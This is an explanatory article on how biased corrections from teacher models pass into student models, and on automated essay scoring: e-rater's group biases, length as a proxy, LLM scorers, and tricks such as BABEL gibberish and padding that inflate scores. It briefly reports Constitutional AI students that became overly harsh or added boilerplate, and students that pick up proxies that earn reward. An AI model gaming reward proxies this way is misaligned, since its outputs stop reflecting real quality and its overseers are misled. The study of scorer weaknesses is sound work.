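# How systematic errors in model-generated corrections propagate into the models trained on them

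## Training a model on another model's corrections

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text, then train it on smaller, more selective material so that it follows instructions and writes well. Increasingly, another language model supplies part of this later material by correcting what the model in training has written. The correcting model is the teacher, which some papers call an editor or a corrector, and the model that learns from the corrections is the student. A correction is any change the teacher makes to a draft, from replacing one word to rewriting the whole text. Teachers make mistakes, and if those mistakes tend in one direction, the student can learn that tendency along with the improvements.

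Suppose a short draft reads, "The ferry leave at nine. The crossing usually takes forty minutes, but it can take longer in winter." A teacher model returns, "The ferry leaves at nine. The crossing takes forty minutes; however, it can take longer in winter."

Changing "leave" to "leaves" is a real repair. Deleting "usually" is a false correction, a change to text that was already acceptable, and it makes this sentence worse by turning a tendency into a rule. Replacing "but" with "however" makes the text neither better nor worse. A teacher that regularly makes this swap has a stylistic preference for one acceptable form over another, but a single swap is not enough to establish a preference because it could be chance. If the ferry actually leaves at ten, the unchanged "nine" is a missed error.

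Nothing in the corrected text separates these changes. The student gets them as a package.

### Imitation and reward

A student model can learn from the package by imitating it. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program runs through the corrected text and adjusts the student to make it more likely to produce that text. It does this token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction to these methods from the AI company Thinking Machines, the student moves toward each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to generate that token. So if the student rarely writes "however", training on a correction that contains the word makes the student much more likely to use it, even if the word didn't fix an error.

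The other way is reinforcement learning. The student gets a score for each draft instead of a text to copy, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. The score can be based on the teacher's corrections, with fewer changes earning a higher reward. The student doesn't have to see the corrected version. It could earn full reward for a ferry text that uses "leaves" and "however", omits "usually", and still has the wrong departure time, because this teacher doesn't correct the time.

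Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which move decided the game. Imitation is more like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice seldom reaches. Imitation gives far more detail per example, but some of that detail is incidental. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), whom the company cites, observed that student models can pick up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

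### Critique and revision

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early large-scale example from the AI company Anthropic, uses both routes. The goal was to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without having people label which answers were harmful. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behavior. Asked in one prompt for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the same model criticize its answer in light of a written principle, drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and rewrite it. The new answer described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

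Bai and colleagues collected four such revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. A separate model trained on human preferences scored each round of revisions as less harmful than the one before, but a similar model for helpfulness scored the revisions lower than the original responses. When they inspected the critiques, they found that their largest model "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", yet the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful.

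The second stage used reinforcement learning. A model chose the less harmful of two answers many thousands of times, and those choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, trained the scoring model that supplied the reward. The reward came from comparing whole answers rather than counting edits, but students that trained too long still became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

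In related work, people wrote the critiques and a model did the rewriting. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had annotators read a model's summary of a Reddit post and describe its most important shortcoming. A large model then wrote five refinements, the same model picked the one that best incorporated the feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. The paper builds on a version they circulated in 2022, and they describe Constitutional AI as a later use of the same method with model-written feedback.

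Human judges preferred the summaries of a student trained on 5,000 refinements to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for a student trained on the human summaries. The difference is small, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, but it is surprising because judges generally rated the human summaries above the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier for the model to imitate.

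Only 57.4 percent of the selected refinements incorporated the annotator's main point, so the student trained on many summaries with errors left uncorrected. The model was also weak at selecting refinements. Its choice beat a randomly chosen refinement in 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest refinement did so in 65 percent. Length was acting as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the desired quality. The experiment doesn't show whether the longer summaries were better or the human judges just preferred length.

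### Correction in 2026

The revisions in Constitutional AI stayed fixed while the student learned from them. Much current work is instead on-policy, meaning that it uses drafts sampled from the current student. Researchers do this because a student trained only on a teacher's texts gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and one early mistake can put it in situations its training never covered.

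In on-policy distillation, a common form of this, the student produces a draft, and the teacher often only computes how probable each of the draft's tokens is in context. Training then discourages the tokens that the teacher rates as less likely than the student did, so the student receives a correction without a corrected text. A large part of the method's appeal is that it can take less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines reproduces figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which distillation reached 74.4 percent on a mathematics benchmark with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6 percent.

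Several released models now use the technique. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using more than ten specialist teachers to train a single student on the student's own outputs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging expert models in the same way, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 also use the technique.

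But a teacher's disagreement with a draft is poor evidence of a fault. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 515-token geometry answer in which the student mistook the hypotenuse of a right triangle for a leg. An ordinary teacher rated 224 of those tokens as less likely than the student had, many of them in correct passages. Much of this disagreement is about style. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that stylistic tokens contributed 6 to 15 times as much to the measured disagreement as mathematical ones.

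Other systems write the correction out as text, and they differ in how much they rewrite. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an editor that replaces only the first span that breaks an instruction. The student continues from there, and the corrective training applies only to the replaced tokens, so that the student doesn't learn to copy the incidental choices in a full rewrite. *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) works at the level of the sentence. A teacher redrafts single steps of the student's reasoning, and the student learns to favor the redraft over its own version. *ReDraft* revises the whole failed answer. Usually the student does this itself while consulting an expert's answer, but small models are bad at it. When the revision instructions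 left out the target answer, models with 32 billion parameters or more still repaired over 94 percent of their failures, while a model with 3 billion repaired under 3 percent. A stronger model has to do the editing for students that small.

Later methods also build directly on Constitutional AI's revision step. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe during further training, uses a guardrail model to flag unsafe answers. Rewriting those answers and adding them to the training data produced safer models than discarding them.

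Many of these methods check a correction before the student learns from it. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a teacher's correction of a wrong answer only if it grades as correct. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that checking the outcome was not enough, since a vague or irrelevant critique can happen to precede a correct answer, so its method also tests whether the critique gave useful guidance. Checks like these work best where an answer is plainly right or wrong. They would catch an arithmetic error but not a stylistic habit such as overusing "however", because most prose has no answer key.

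### Random and systematic error

A teacher model's error rate is a poor predictor of what its student will learn. Suppose two teachers each review the same 1,000 acceptable sentences, 100 of which contain a hedge such as "usually". Each teacher makes 100 false corrections, so both have an error rate of 10 percent. Teacher A's false corrections are spread randomly, with about 10 in hedged sentences and 90 in the rest, and they vary in kind: some drop a word and others swap one. Teacher B deletes the hedge from all 100 hedged sentences and leaves the other 900 unchanged.

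Teacher A makes random errors. Among texts of equal quality, no feature of the text affects whether an error occurs. Teacher B makes systematic errors, because its errors depend on whether the text contains a hedge.

A student that imitates Teacher A still sees about 90 hedges left in place, and the changes are too scattered for it to learn a single habit from them. A student that imitates Teacher B sees no hedges, so it may learn to drop them even where the facts call for one. The effect is similar when the student is trained on reward. Teacher A makes as many changes on average to a hedged draft as to an unhedged one, so the student gains nothing by avoiding hedges, whereas Teacher B lowers the reward for every hedge.

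Random errors obscure the real repairs, so the student may need more training data to learn them. The example also depends on Teacher A's changes being varied. If a teacher inserted "however" into randomly chosen sentences, its student would still learn to insert the word.

Real teachers can have errors of Teacher B's kind without anyone intending it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a result in mathematical reasoning where a teacher reached the right answer less often the more student writing it had to continue from. Measuring the teacher's accuracy on problems it started from scratch would not have revealed this.

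### Why essay scoring is useful evidence

Machines have scored essays since the 1960s, long before language models began correcting one another. Human examiners have scored many of the same essays, so researchers can calculate signed bias, the average of the machine's score minus the human score, which is negative when the machine gives lower scores. Calculating it separately for long and short essays, or for different groups of writers, can reveal systematic errors that an overall average would hide. Writers who work out what raises their score change how they write, and a student model trained with reinforcement learning likewise shifts toward whatever earns reward.

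The comparison has limits. A score supplies no replacement text, so essay scoring is closer to learning from reward than to learning by imitation. The learners are also people rather than models. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compares feedback for language models with research on human learning, including a 1996 analysis by Kluger and DeNisi in which feedback made learners' performance worse in 38 percent of cases. In the accounts it reviews, people who receive feedback first judge the feedback and the task, and that judgment affects what they do next. A person can decide that a correction is wrong and ignore it. Supervised fine-tuning has no such step, so training pushes the student toward a bad correction unless the developer filters it out beforehand.

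## How automated essay scores differ from human scores

Ellis Page built the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. Page designed it to predict the score a teacher would give, using features a computer could measure, rather than to read an essay the way a teacher does. Later programs kept that aim. The best documented of them is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. ETS began using e-rater alongside human raters to score GRE essays in 2008.

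### Weights fitted to human scores

To build such a program, developers choose features that it can measure in any essay, such as the number of spelling errors or the average word length. They then take essays that human raters have already scored and find a weight for each feature. For an essay with feature values x₁, x₂ and so on, the predicted score is a weighted total:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

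The fitting procedure finds the weights (the b's) that minimize the squared differences between predicted and human scores. The program can then score new essays without a human.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, describes 11 features that e-rater uses to score essays. Nine cover the quality of the writing, including its organization, its vocabulary and more than 30 types of error. The other two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic. ETS tested a reduced version that used one set of weights for every topic and dropped those two features, which left it measuring almost nothing about what an essay said. On essays that take a position on an issue, the reduced version's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full version and 0.74 for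 a second human rater. On essays that critique an argument, the correlation was 0.76 for the reduced version and 0.79 for the full one. ETS adopted the reduced version for the GRE.

A scoring program can give weight to any feature that correlates with human scores, even if the feature isn't part of good writing. Word count correlates well with scores on timed tests, where stronger writers usually write more. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between word count and human score in 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Given the spread of lengths and scores, a program that used only word count would add about half a point, on a six-point scale, for every 100 extra words, whatever the words were.

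In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman quotes two ETS researchers, Attali and Burstein, who conceded in 2006 that a scorer using length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. E-rater has no feature called word count, but the product of two of its features is roughly the length of the essay. The organization feature counts the parts of an essay, such as the thesis, main points and conclusion, and the development feature is the average number of words in each part. Perelman reports that Attali and another ETS researcher later found they could replace both features with a word count.

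### Differences between groups of writers

Weights fitted in this way make the average error zero across the essays used for fitting, so researchers have to look for signed bias group by group.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human scores on GRE essays with scores from e-rater, an automated scoring program, in a 2012 study that Wendler and Bridgeman summarize. The average scores were nearly the same for most groups. The main exception was test takers from mainland China, whose issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters, a difference of 0.45 points on a six-point scale. African American test takers had a smaller gap in the other direction, as their argument essays averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. In a 1999 study, an older version of e-rater also scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and scored Arabic and Spanish speakers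 lower.

A second ETS team, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, found the same 0.45-point gap for mainland China in issue essays from 2009 and 2010. The signed bias was −0.03 for Taiwan, +0.07 for India and −0.07 for African American test takers. On argument essays, the gaps for Taiwanese and African American test takers were large enough for the team to investigate, and e-rater scored both groups lower than human raters did.

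Writers in Taiwan and mainland China share a language, so Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching caused the difference. Some schools in mainland China taught students to memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters mark down text that has little to do with the question, but e-rater couldn't detect it. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where memorized passages are harder to fit in, and this supports the coaching explanation.

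Ramineni and colleagues found that the issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and had higher feature scores for organization and vocabulary, but also contained more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Five expert raters then rescored 403 essays from the mainland Chinese, Taiwanese and African American groups, chosen from those on which e-rater and the original raters disagreed most. The team concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content.

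The way the program combines its features makes this worse. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, observed that human raters seem to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might decide, for example, that an essay can't score above 3 if its errors make it hard to follow. A weighted sum has no such ceiling, so a few more paragraphs can make up for the points lost to errors.

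These findings explain the overscoring better than the underscoring. The gap for African American writers could come from too little credit for content, which would lower some scores, or from too much credit for length, which would hurt any group that wrote shorter essays. The averages can't show which explanation is correct.

ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check on the human score. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the human rater's, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS expected to need a second reading for 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays.

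### Language models as scorers

A language model can score an essay without fitted weights if the user describes the scale, pastes in the essay and asks for a number. Kucia and colleagues tested five openly available models this way: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The essays came from three collections with human scores. ASAP 2.0, the American school essays mentioned above, has one overall score per essay, from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on each of six traits. DREsS has 8,487 essays by students of English as a foreign language, scored from 1 to 5 on each of three traits.

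Each model scored the essays with two prompts. The short one gave only the scale and, for ELLIPSE and DREsS, the names of the traits. The long one gave the full scoring guide, which describes what each score requires. The average signed bias was negative in all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, meaning the models scored lower than the human raters on average. GPT-OSS 120B was the harshest, averaging 1.57 points below the human scores on ELLIPSE with the short prompt. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human scores, ahead of the much larger 405B version. The 70B model's results by trait follow, where spread is the standard deviation of the scores.

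| Collection and trait | Signed bias, short prompt | Signed bias, full guide | Spread of human scores | Spread of model scores, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | −0.39 | −0.05 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
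| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| DREsS, content | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DREsS, organization | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| DREsS, language | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With the short prompt, the model scored grammar more than one point too low on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on formal correctness, while human raters forgive errors that don't obscure the message. E-rater, by contrast, was too lenient on errors. Automated scorers are not consistently harsher or more lenient than people, so each one needs to be checked separately.

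The full guide helped with the single overall score but made most of the trait scores harsher. This may be because describing several traits at once gives the model too many conditions to apply, though the researchers didn't test this. The Llama models date from 2024, and the study didn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so these errors may be larger or smaller in the models that developers now use as teachers.

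Harsh scoring alone needn't harm a student model. If a scorer takes one point off every draft for grammar, the best draft still scores highest, and a student trained on those scores learns what it would have learned without the deduction. Problems arise when the deduction depends on features of the text. An average bias of −1.04 could come from a uniform deduction or from one that varies with the text.

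Quadratic weighted kappa, the study's measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.20 for grammar and 0.57 for cohesion. Kappa equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. A constant deduction increases that last term and lowers kappa, even if the essays stay in the same order. Without the difference in means, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.49 for grammar and 0.58 for cohesion, so most of the model's apparent weakness on grammar came from a constant deduction. For content in DREsS, the average bias was close to zero, but kappa was still only about 0.4 because the model scored some essays too high and others too low.

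### A narrower range of scores

In every row of the table, the model's scores are less spread out than the human scores. The model used the top and bottom of the scale less often, so it tended to underrate the best essays and overrate the worst.

Scorers with fitted weights also produce a narrower range of scores than humans do. When a program minimizes squared error, the spread of its predictions equals the spread of the human scores multiplied by the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.8, the predictions have a fifth less spread than the human scores. An early version of e-rater bunched its scores around the average, and in later research ETS stretched the predictions to match the human spread. Llama was not fitted to these scores, so that arithmetic doesn't apply to it, and Kucia and colleagues don't explain why its range is narrow. Including the full guide in the prompt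 widened the spread on ASAP 2.0 from 0.72 to 0.91, but narrowed it for grammar from 0.54 to 0.37.

If an automated scorer rates weak essays too high and strong essays too low, its average bias can still be near zero because the errors cancel. The narrower range of scores also leaves less difference between a good draft and a mediocre one, so random errors of the same size are more likely to put them in the wrong order.

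### Separate criteria inside the model

A model that scores grammar and cohesion separately seems to judge them separately. In *Inside the Scorer* (October 2026), Huang, Wang and Hsieh looked for those separate judgments inside 25 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models were small, with at most 10.31 billion parameters. The essays came from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan that human raters score on six criteria.

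The researchers had another model, Llama 3.3, make 26 good responses worse on one criterion at a time. Two trained raters, working separately, correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 results. The researchers then compared each scoring model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for the good and damaged versions, and used the average difference for each criterion as that criterion's direction. If a model handles the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction to its activations should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar, and adding the vocabulary direction should raise it much less.

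For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. Its advantage over a mismatched direction was only 0.0074 points, less than 2 percent of the effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, and the one for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect on the score. After the researchers removed the part that the directions had in common, what was left no longer raised scores.

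Human scores may also move together across criteria. A rater who likes an essay overall tends to mark it up on every criterion, which researchers call a halo effect, but Huang and colleagues had no human scores by criterion for comparison. Their models also scored essays poorly, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, although the seven best showed the same pattern. The result is compatible with the large gap between Llama's grammar and cohesion scores, because a model's average score could differ between criteria even if its scores on all of them rise and fall together. If the larger models used as teachers also score this way, a student model rewarded for relevance could get some of that reward by fixing its spelling.

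### The writer's identity

E-rater measures only the text, so the group differences in its scores came from how the groups wrote. A language model's scores could also depend on who the writer seems to be, if the prompt gives a name or first language or the essay contains clues. Huang and colleagues list demographic bias among the problems that earlier studies found in language models' ratings.

Researchers can look for such bias by comparing group averages, as ETS did. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a language model, to score persuasive student essays and compared its scores by gender, race and English-learner status. Averages can reveal a gap but not its cause, because the groups wrote different essays. To isolate the effect of identity, a researcher has to submit the same essay several times, changing only the writer's stated race,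 gender or first language, and see whether the score or written feedback changes.

A score that changes with information about the writer isn't always wrong, because human raters often adjust their expectations to a writer's age and first language. The prompts in Kucia and colleagues' study left that information out, and the researchers think this may have led the models to hold everyone to the standard of an ideal native speaker. If so, telling a model that the writer is learning English might bring its grammar scores closer to the human ones, though the researchers didn't test this. The same information could also lead a model to expect less of a writer and overlook real faults.

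### Whether length is a sign of quality

Newer scorers can use essay length even without a feature that measures it. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, studied neural networks that learn their own features from essays. These networks often average their outputs over the words in an essay, which removes most of the information about its length. Jeon and Strube restored that information by dividing the summed outputs by the typical essay length for the topic instead of the essay's own length. On the original ASAP essays, an older collection than ASAP 2.0, this raised a simple network's kappa from 0.736 to 0.766, level with more elaborate systems. It made no difference on essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, where the correlation between length and score was 0.59, compared with 0.70 for ASAP.

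They concluded that the elaborate systems might owe part of their success to essay length. But the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because about 70 percent of the gain came from one of the eight ASAP topics, where length and score had an unusually weak correlation.

The results for language models are mixed. In Kucia and colleagues' study, word count correlated with human scores on ASAP 2.0 at 0.71 and with Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. On ELLIPSE, the correlation was lower for human scores (0.18) than for the model's (0.33), and on DREsS the two were almost equal (0.37 and 0.39). The researchers take the ASAP result as a sign that the model follows the scoring criteria and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality.

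Random error may be a simpler explanation for the model's weaker correlation with length on ASAP 2.0. Its scores there have a correlation of about 0.6 with the human scores, going by the published figures, and the human scores have a correlation of 0.71 with length. If the model's scores were related to length only through their agreement with the human scores, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 times 0.71, or 0.43. The actual figure is 0.47, so the model could be treating length just as the human raters do, with more random error. By the same reasoning, its correlation with length on ELLIPSE and DREsS should have been lower than the human one, but it was higher. Something about longer essays raised the model's scores on those datasets beyond what the human scores account for.

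Longer essays may score well because they contain more argument and evidence, because fluent writers write both more and better, or because raters are impressed by length. The first two explanations involve quality, but all three would produce the same correlation between length and score.

Perelman argues that essay length predicts scores mainly because of test conditions. When students have 25 minutes to write about a subject they may never have considered, length predicts 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. With an hour it predicts about 20 percent, and with 72 hours 10 percent or less. In one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it predicted 1.7 percent. Perelman reasons that if length were a real part of good writing, it would still affect scores when writers have time and know their subject. But the comparison mixes different students and tasks, and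 a word limit alone weakens the correlation by making the essays similar in length.

Other researchers reply that an argument needs a certain length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work and adds a reason specific to foreign languages. Someone who struggles with grammar and vocabulary has less attention left for content, so the ability to write at length is a sign of skill. The paper also cites a study of primary school writing in which length correlated with overall quality at 0.62 but with correct grammar and spelling at only 0.09.

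They then examined the question in two ways. The first used 2,389 essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening scores, and confidence in writing English into one measure of proficiency. Together with background factors such as gender and country, this measure explained 38 percent of the variation in expert scores. Adding word count raised that to 62 percent. So the experts gave higher scores to longer essays even among students of similar proficiency. That might be bias, or length might reflect writing skills that the proficiency measure missed.

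The second was an experiment in which the researchers chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores, and asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine each. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70, the opposite of what a bias toward length would produce. The difference was largest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

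The trainees may have rated long, weak essays lower because they dislike them, or because the experts had given extra credit for length. If the experts had, a long essay they scored 2 would be worse than a short essay with the same score, and a fair reader would rate it lower, as the trainees did. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think beginners are unlikely to be less biased than trained experts. They conclude that rewarding length is at least partly justified in a timed essay but might not be in an email, where readers expect writers to be brief.

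Every signed bias in this section has the same problem, because each is measured against human scores. If human raters give too much credit for length, a machine that copies their scores exactly will show no bias.

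## How writers raise automated scores without writing better

When a writer raises an essay's score by pasting in the same paragraph several times, readers can tell that the essay hasn't improved, even without a perfect standard of good writing.

### Experts who set out to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people who knew a lot about writing to trick e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program. The 27 who took part included linguistics professors, students, a language center coordinator and some of ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. For each GRE question, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then scored the essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

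Inflating a score was much easier than deflating one. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Twenty of those scored at least one point above the readers' average on the six-point scale, including three that scored at least three points above it. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only 10 did.

Powers and colleagues found that repetition was the most effective trick. Some writers copied the same paragraphs repeatedly, while others reworded the first sentence, swapped a few key words and shuffled the rest. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay had complex sentences and vocabulary relevant to the topic. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, e-rater gave its top score to some essays that human readers scored very low, including some that agreed with an argument they were supposed to critique. It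 underrated some essays that had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

Some of the smaller gaps may only reflect this early e-rater's tendency to bunch scores around the average, which raised the score of any bad essay. But bunching can't explain a gap of three points, and the program's overall accuracy fell too far for bunching to be the main cause. In a companion study of essays written in good faith, e-rater came within a point of human raters 93 percent of the time. On the trick essays it did so about 65 percent of the time, while the two readers still came within a point of each other 92 percent of the time.

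In a 2014 summary of the work, Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

### Nonsense with the right features

To find out whether only expert writers could fool automated scoring, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, tested it with computer-generated nonsense. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in 2014, meeting weekly for four weeks. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense full of long, rare words, which e-rater's published design rewarded. One essay that received a 6 includes the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

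Perelman submitted BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the score and word count of 38 of these essays, none of which scored below 4.

| Length of BABEL essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 words | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Perelman made longer BABEL essays by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. The longer essays scored higher, but not for arguing more, because no BABEL essay contains an argument.

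Other scoring programs did no better. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that a BABEL essay got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutorial program that used the same scoring technology as the business school admission test.

ETS responded by building a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and raised no warnings. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate these essays from real ones with similar scores, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 held-out essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests, it flagged 90, and human raters had already given 89 of those the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

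The classifier used the same measurements that had led e-rater to overrate the BABEL essays. For example, the vocabulary sophistication values of the BABEL essays didn't overlap with those of the real ones. E-rater's weighted sum gives more credit for an absurdly high value, whereas a classifier can learn that no honest writer produces one.

Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem, because no student could use BABEL during a test. Students can, however, pad their essays and memorize rare words, and he expected the detector to miss that. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL and acknowledge that nonsense mixed into a reasonable essay would be harder to spot.

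Perelman's experiment shows convincingly that e-rater doesn't check whether an essay means anything, since it gave 16 top scores to gibberish. But no students took part, so the experiment can't show how many points a coached student would gain. ETS showed that it could catch BABEL essays with almost no harm to honest writers, but not that the scorer itself could recognize nonsense. Without the detector, the 2016 version of e-rater still gave most BABEL essays between 3 and 5, despite its new features for grammar and coherence. A padded student essay would have feature values much closer to those of ordinary essays, so the detector would have little basis for flagging it.

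Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, where test takers summarize two sources, the BABEL and real essays overlapped considerably.

Human raters would catch a BABEL essay on the real GRE, because a large disagreement with e-rater brings in a second reader. This safeguard is less effective against tricks that raise e-rater's score only slightly. By 2020, according to the ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed. If padding raised e-rater's score from 4 to 4.4 while the human gave a 4, and ETS counted that as close agreement, the writer would get 4.2 instead of 4.

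### Longer words and memorized sentences

A student who can't write like BABEL might still memorize a list of impressive synonyms. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested this strategy for ETS in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. They took real GRE essays and automatically replaced up to 5 percent of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, e-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 percent of the essays.

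Perelman objects that 5 percent is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The objection has some force because e-rater measures average word length across the whole essay. If each replacement is three letters longer than the original, changing 5 percent of the words raises that average by only 0.15 letters. So the study is good evidence that replacing a few words with longer ones seldom raises the score, but it doesn't show what happens when a writer uses long words throughout or combines them with padding, both of which BABEL did.

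Results for one scorer are also a poor guide to results for another. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues review, Higgins and Heilman altered short answers in three ways: lengthening them, reusing words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. The effects varied greatly across the three open-source scorers they tested. They concluded that nobody could predict a scorer's weaknesses from its design alone.

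Memorizing whole sentences takes less skill than choosing synonyms, and test-preparation teachers openly teach it. TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes* describes how teachers prepare students for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. If almost any position can be defended on health grounds, a student can memorize a topic sentence that begins "To begin with", leaves a blank for the subject and claims that the subject improves physical health. The student needs no knowledge of e-rater because the teacher has already worked out what raises its scores.

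Students used formulas like this on human readers too. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which a whole batch of papers repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognized the formula immediately. Each connector was presumably acceptable where it stood, and the pattern became obvious only across paragraphs and papers. A program that scores each essay separately and gives credit for transition words has no basis for marking the formula down.

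ETS researchers linked the gap on GRE essays from mainland China to memorized text. ETS later changed the questions as well as the scoring. A revised question might ask the test taker to examine an argument's unstated assumptions instead of responding to it generally, which makes an all-purpose essay harder to reuse. In a trial of these questions with 17,356 responses, included in Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater and human scores had nearly the same average for most question types. But the test takers were volunteers whose answers didn't count, so they had little reason to use memorized material.

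### Revising after automated feedback

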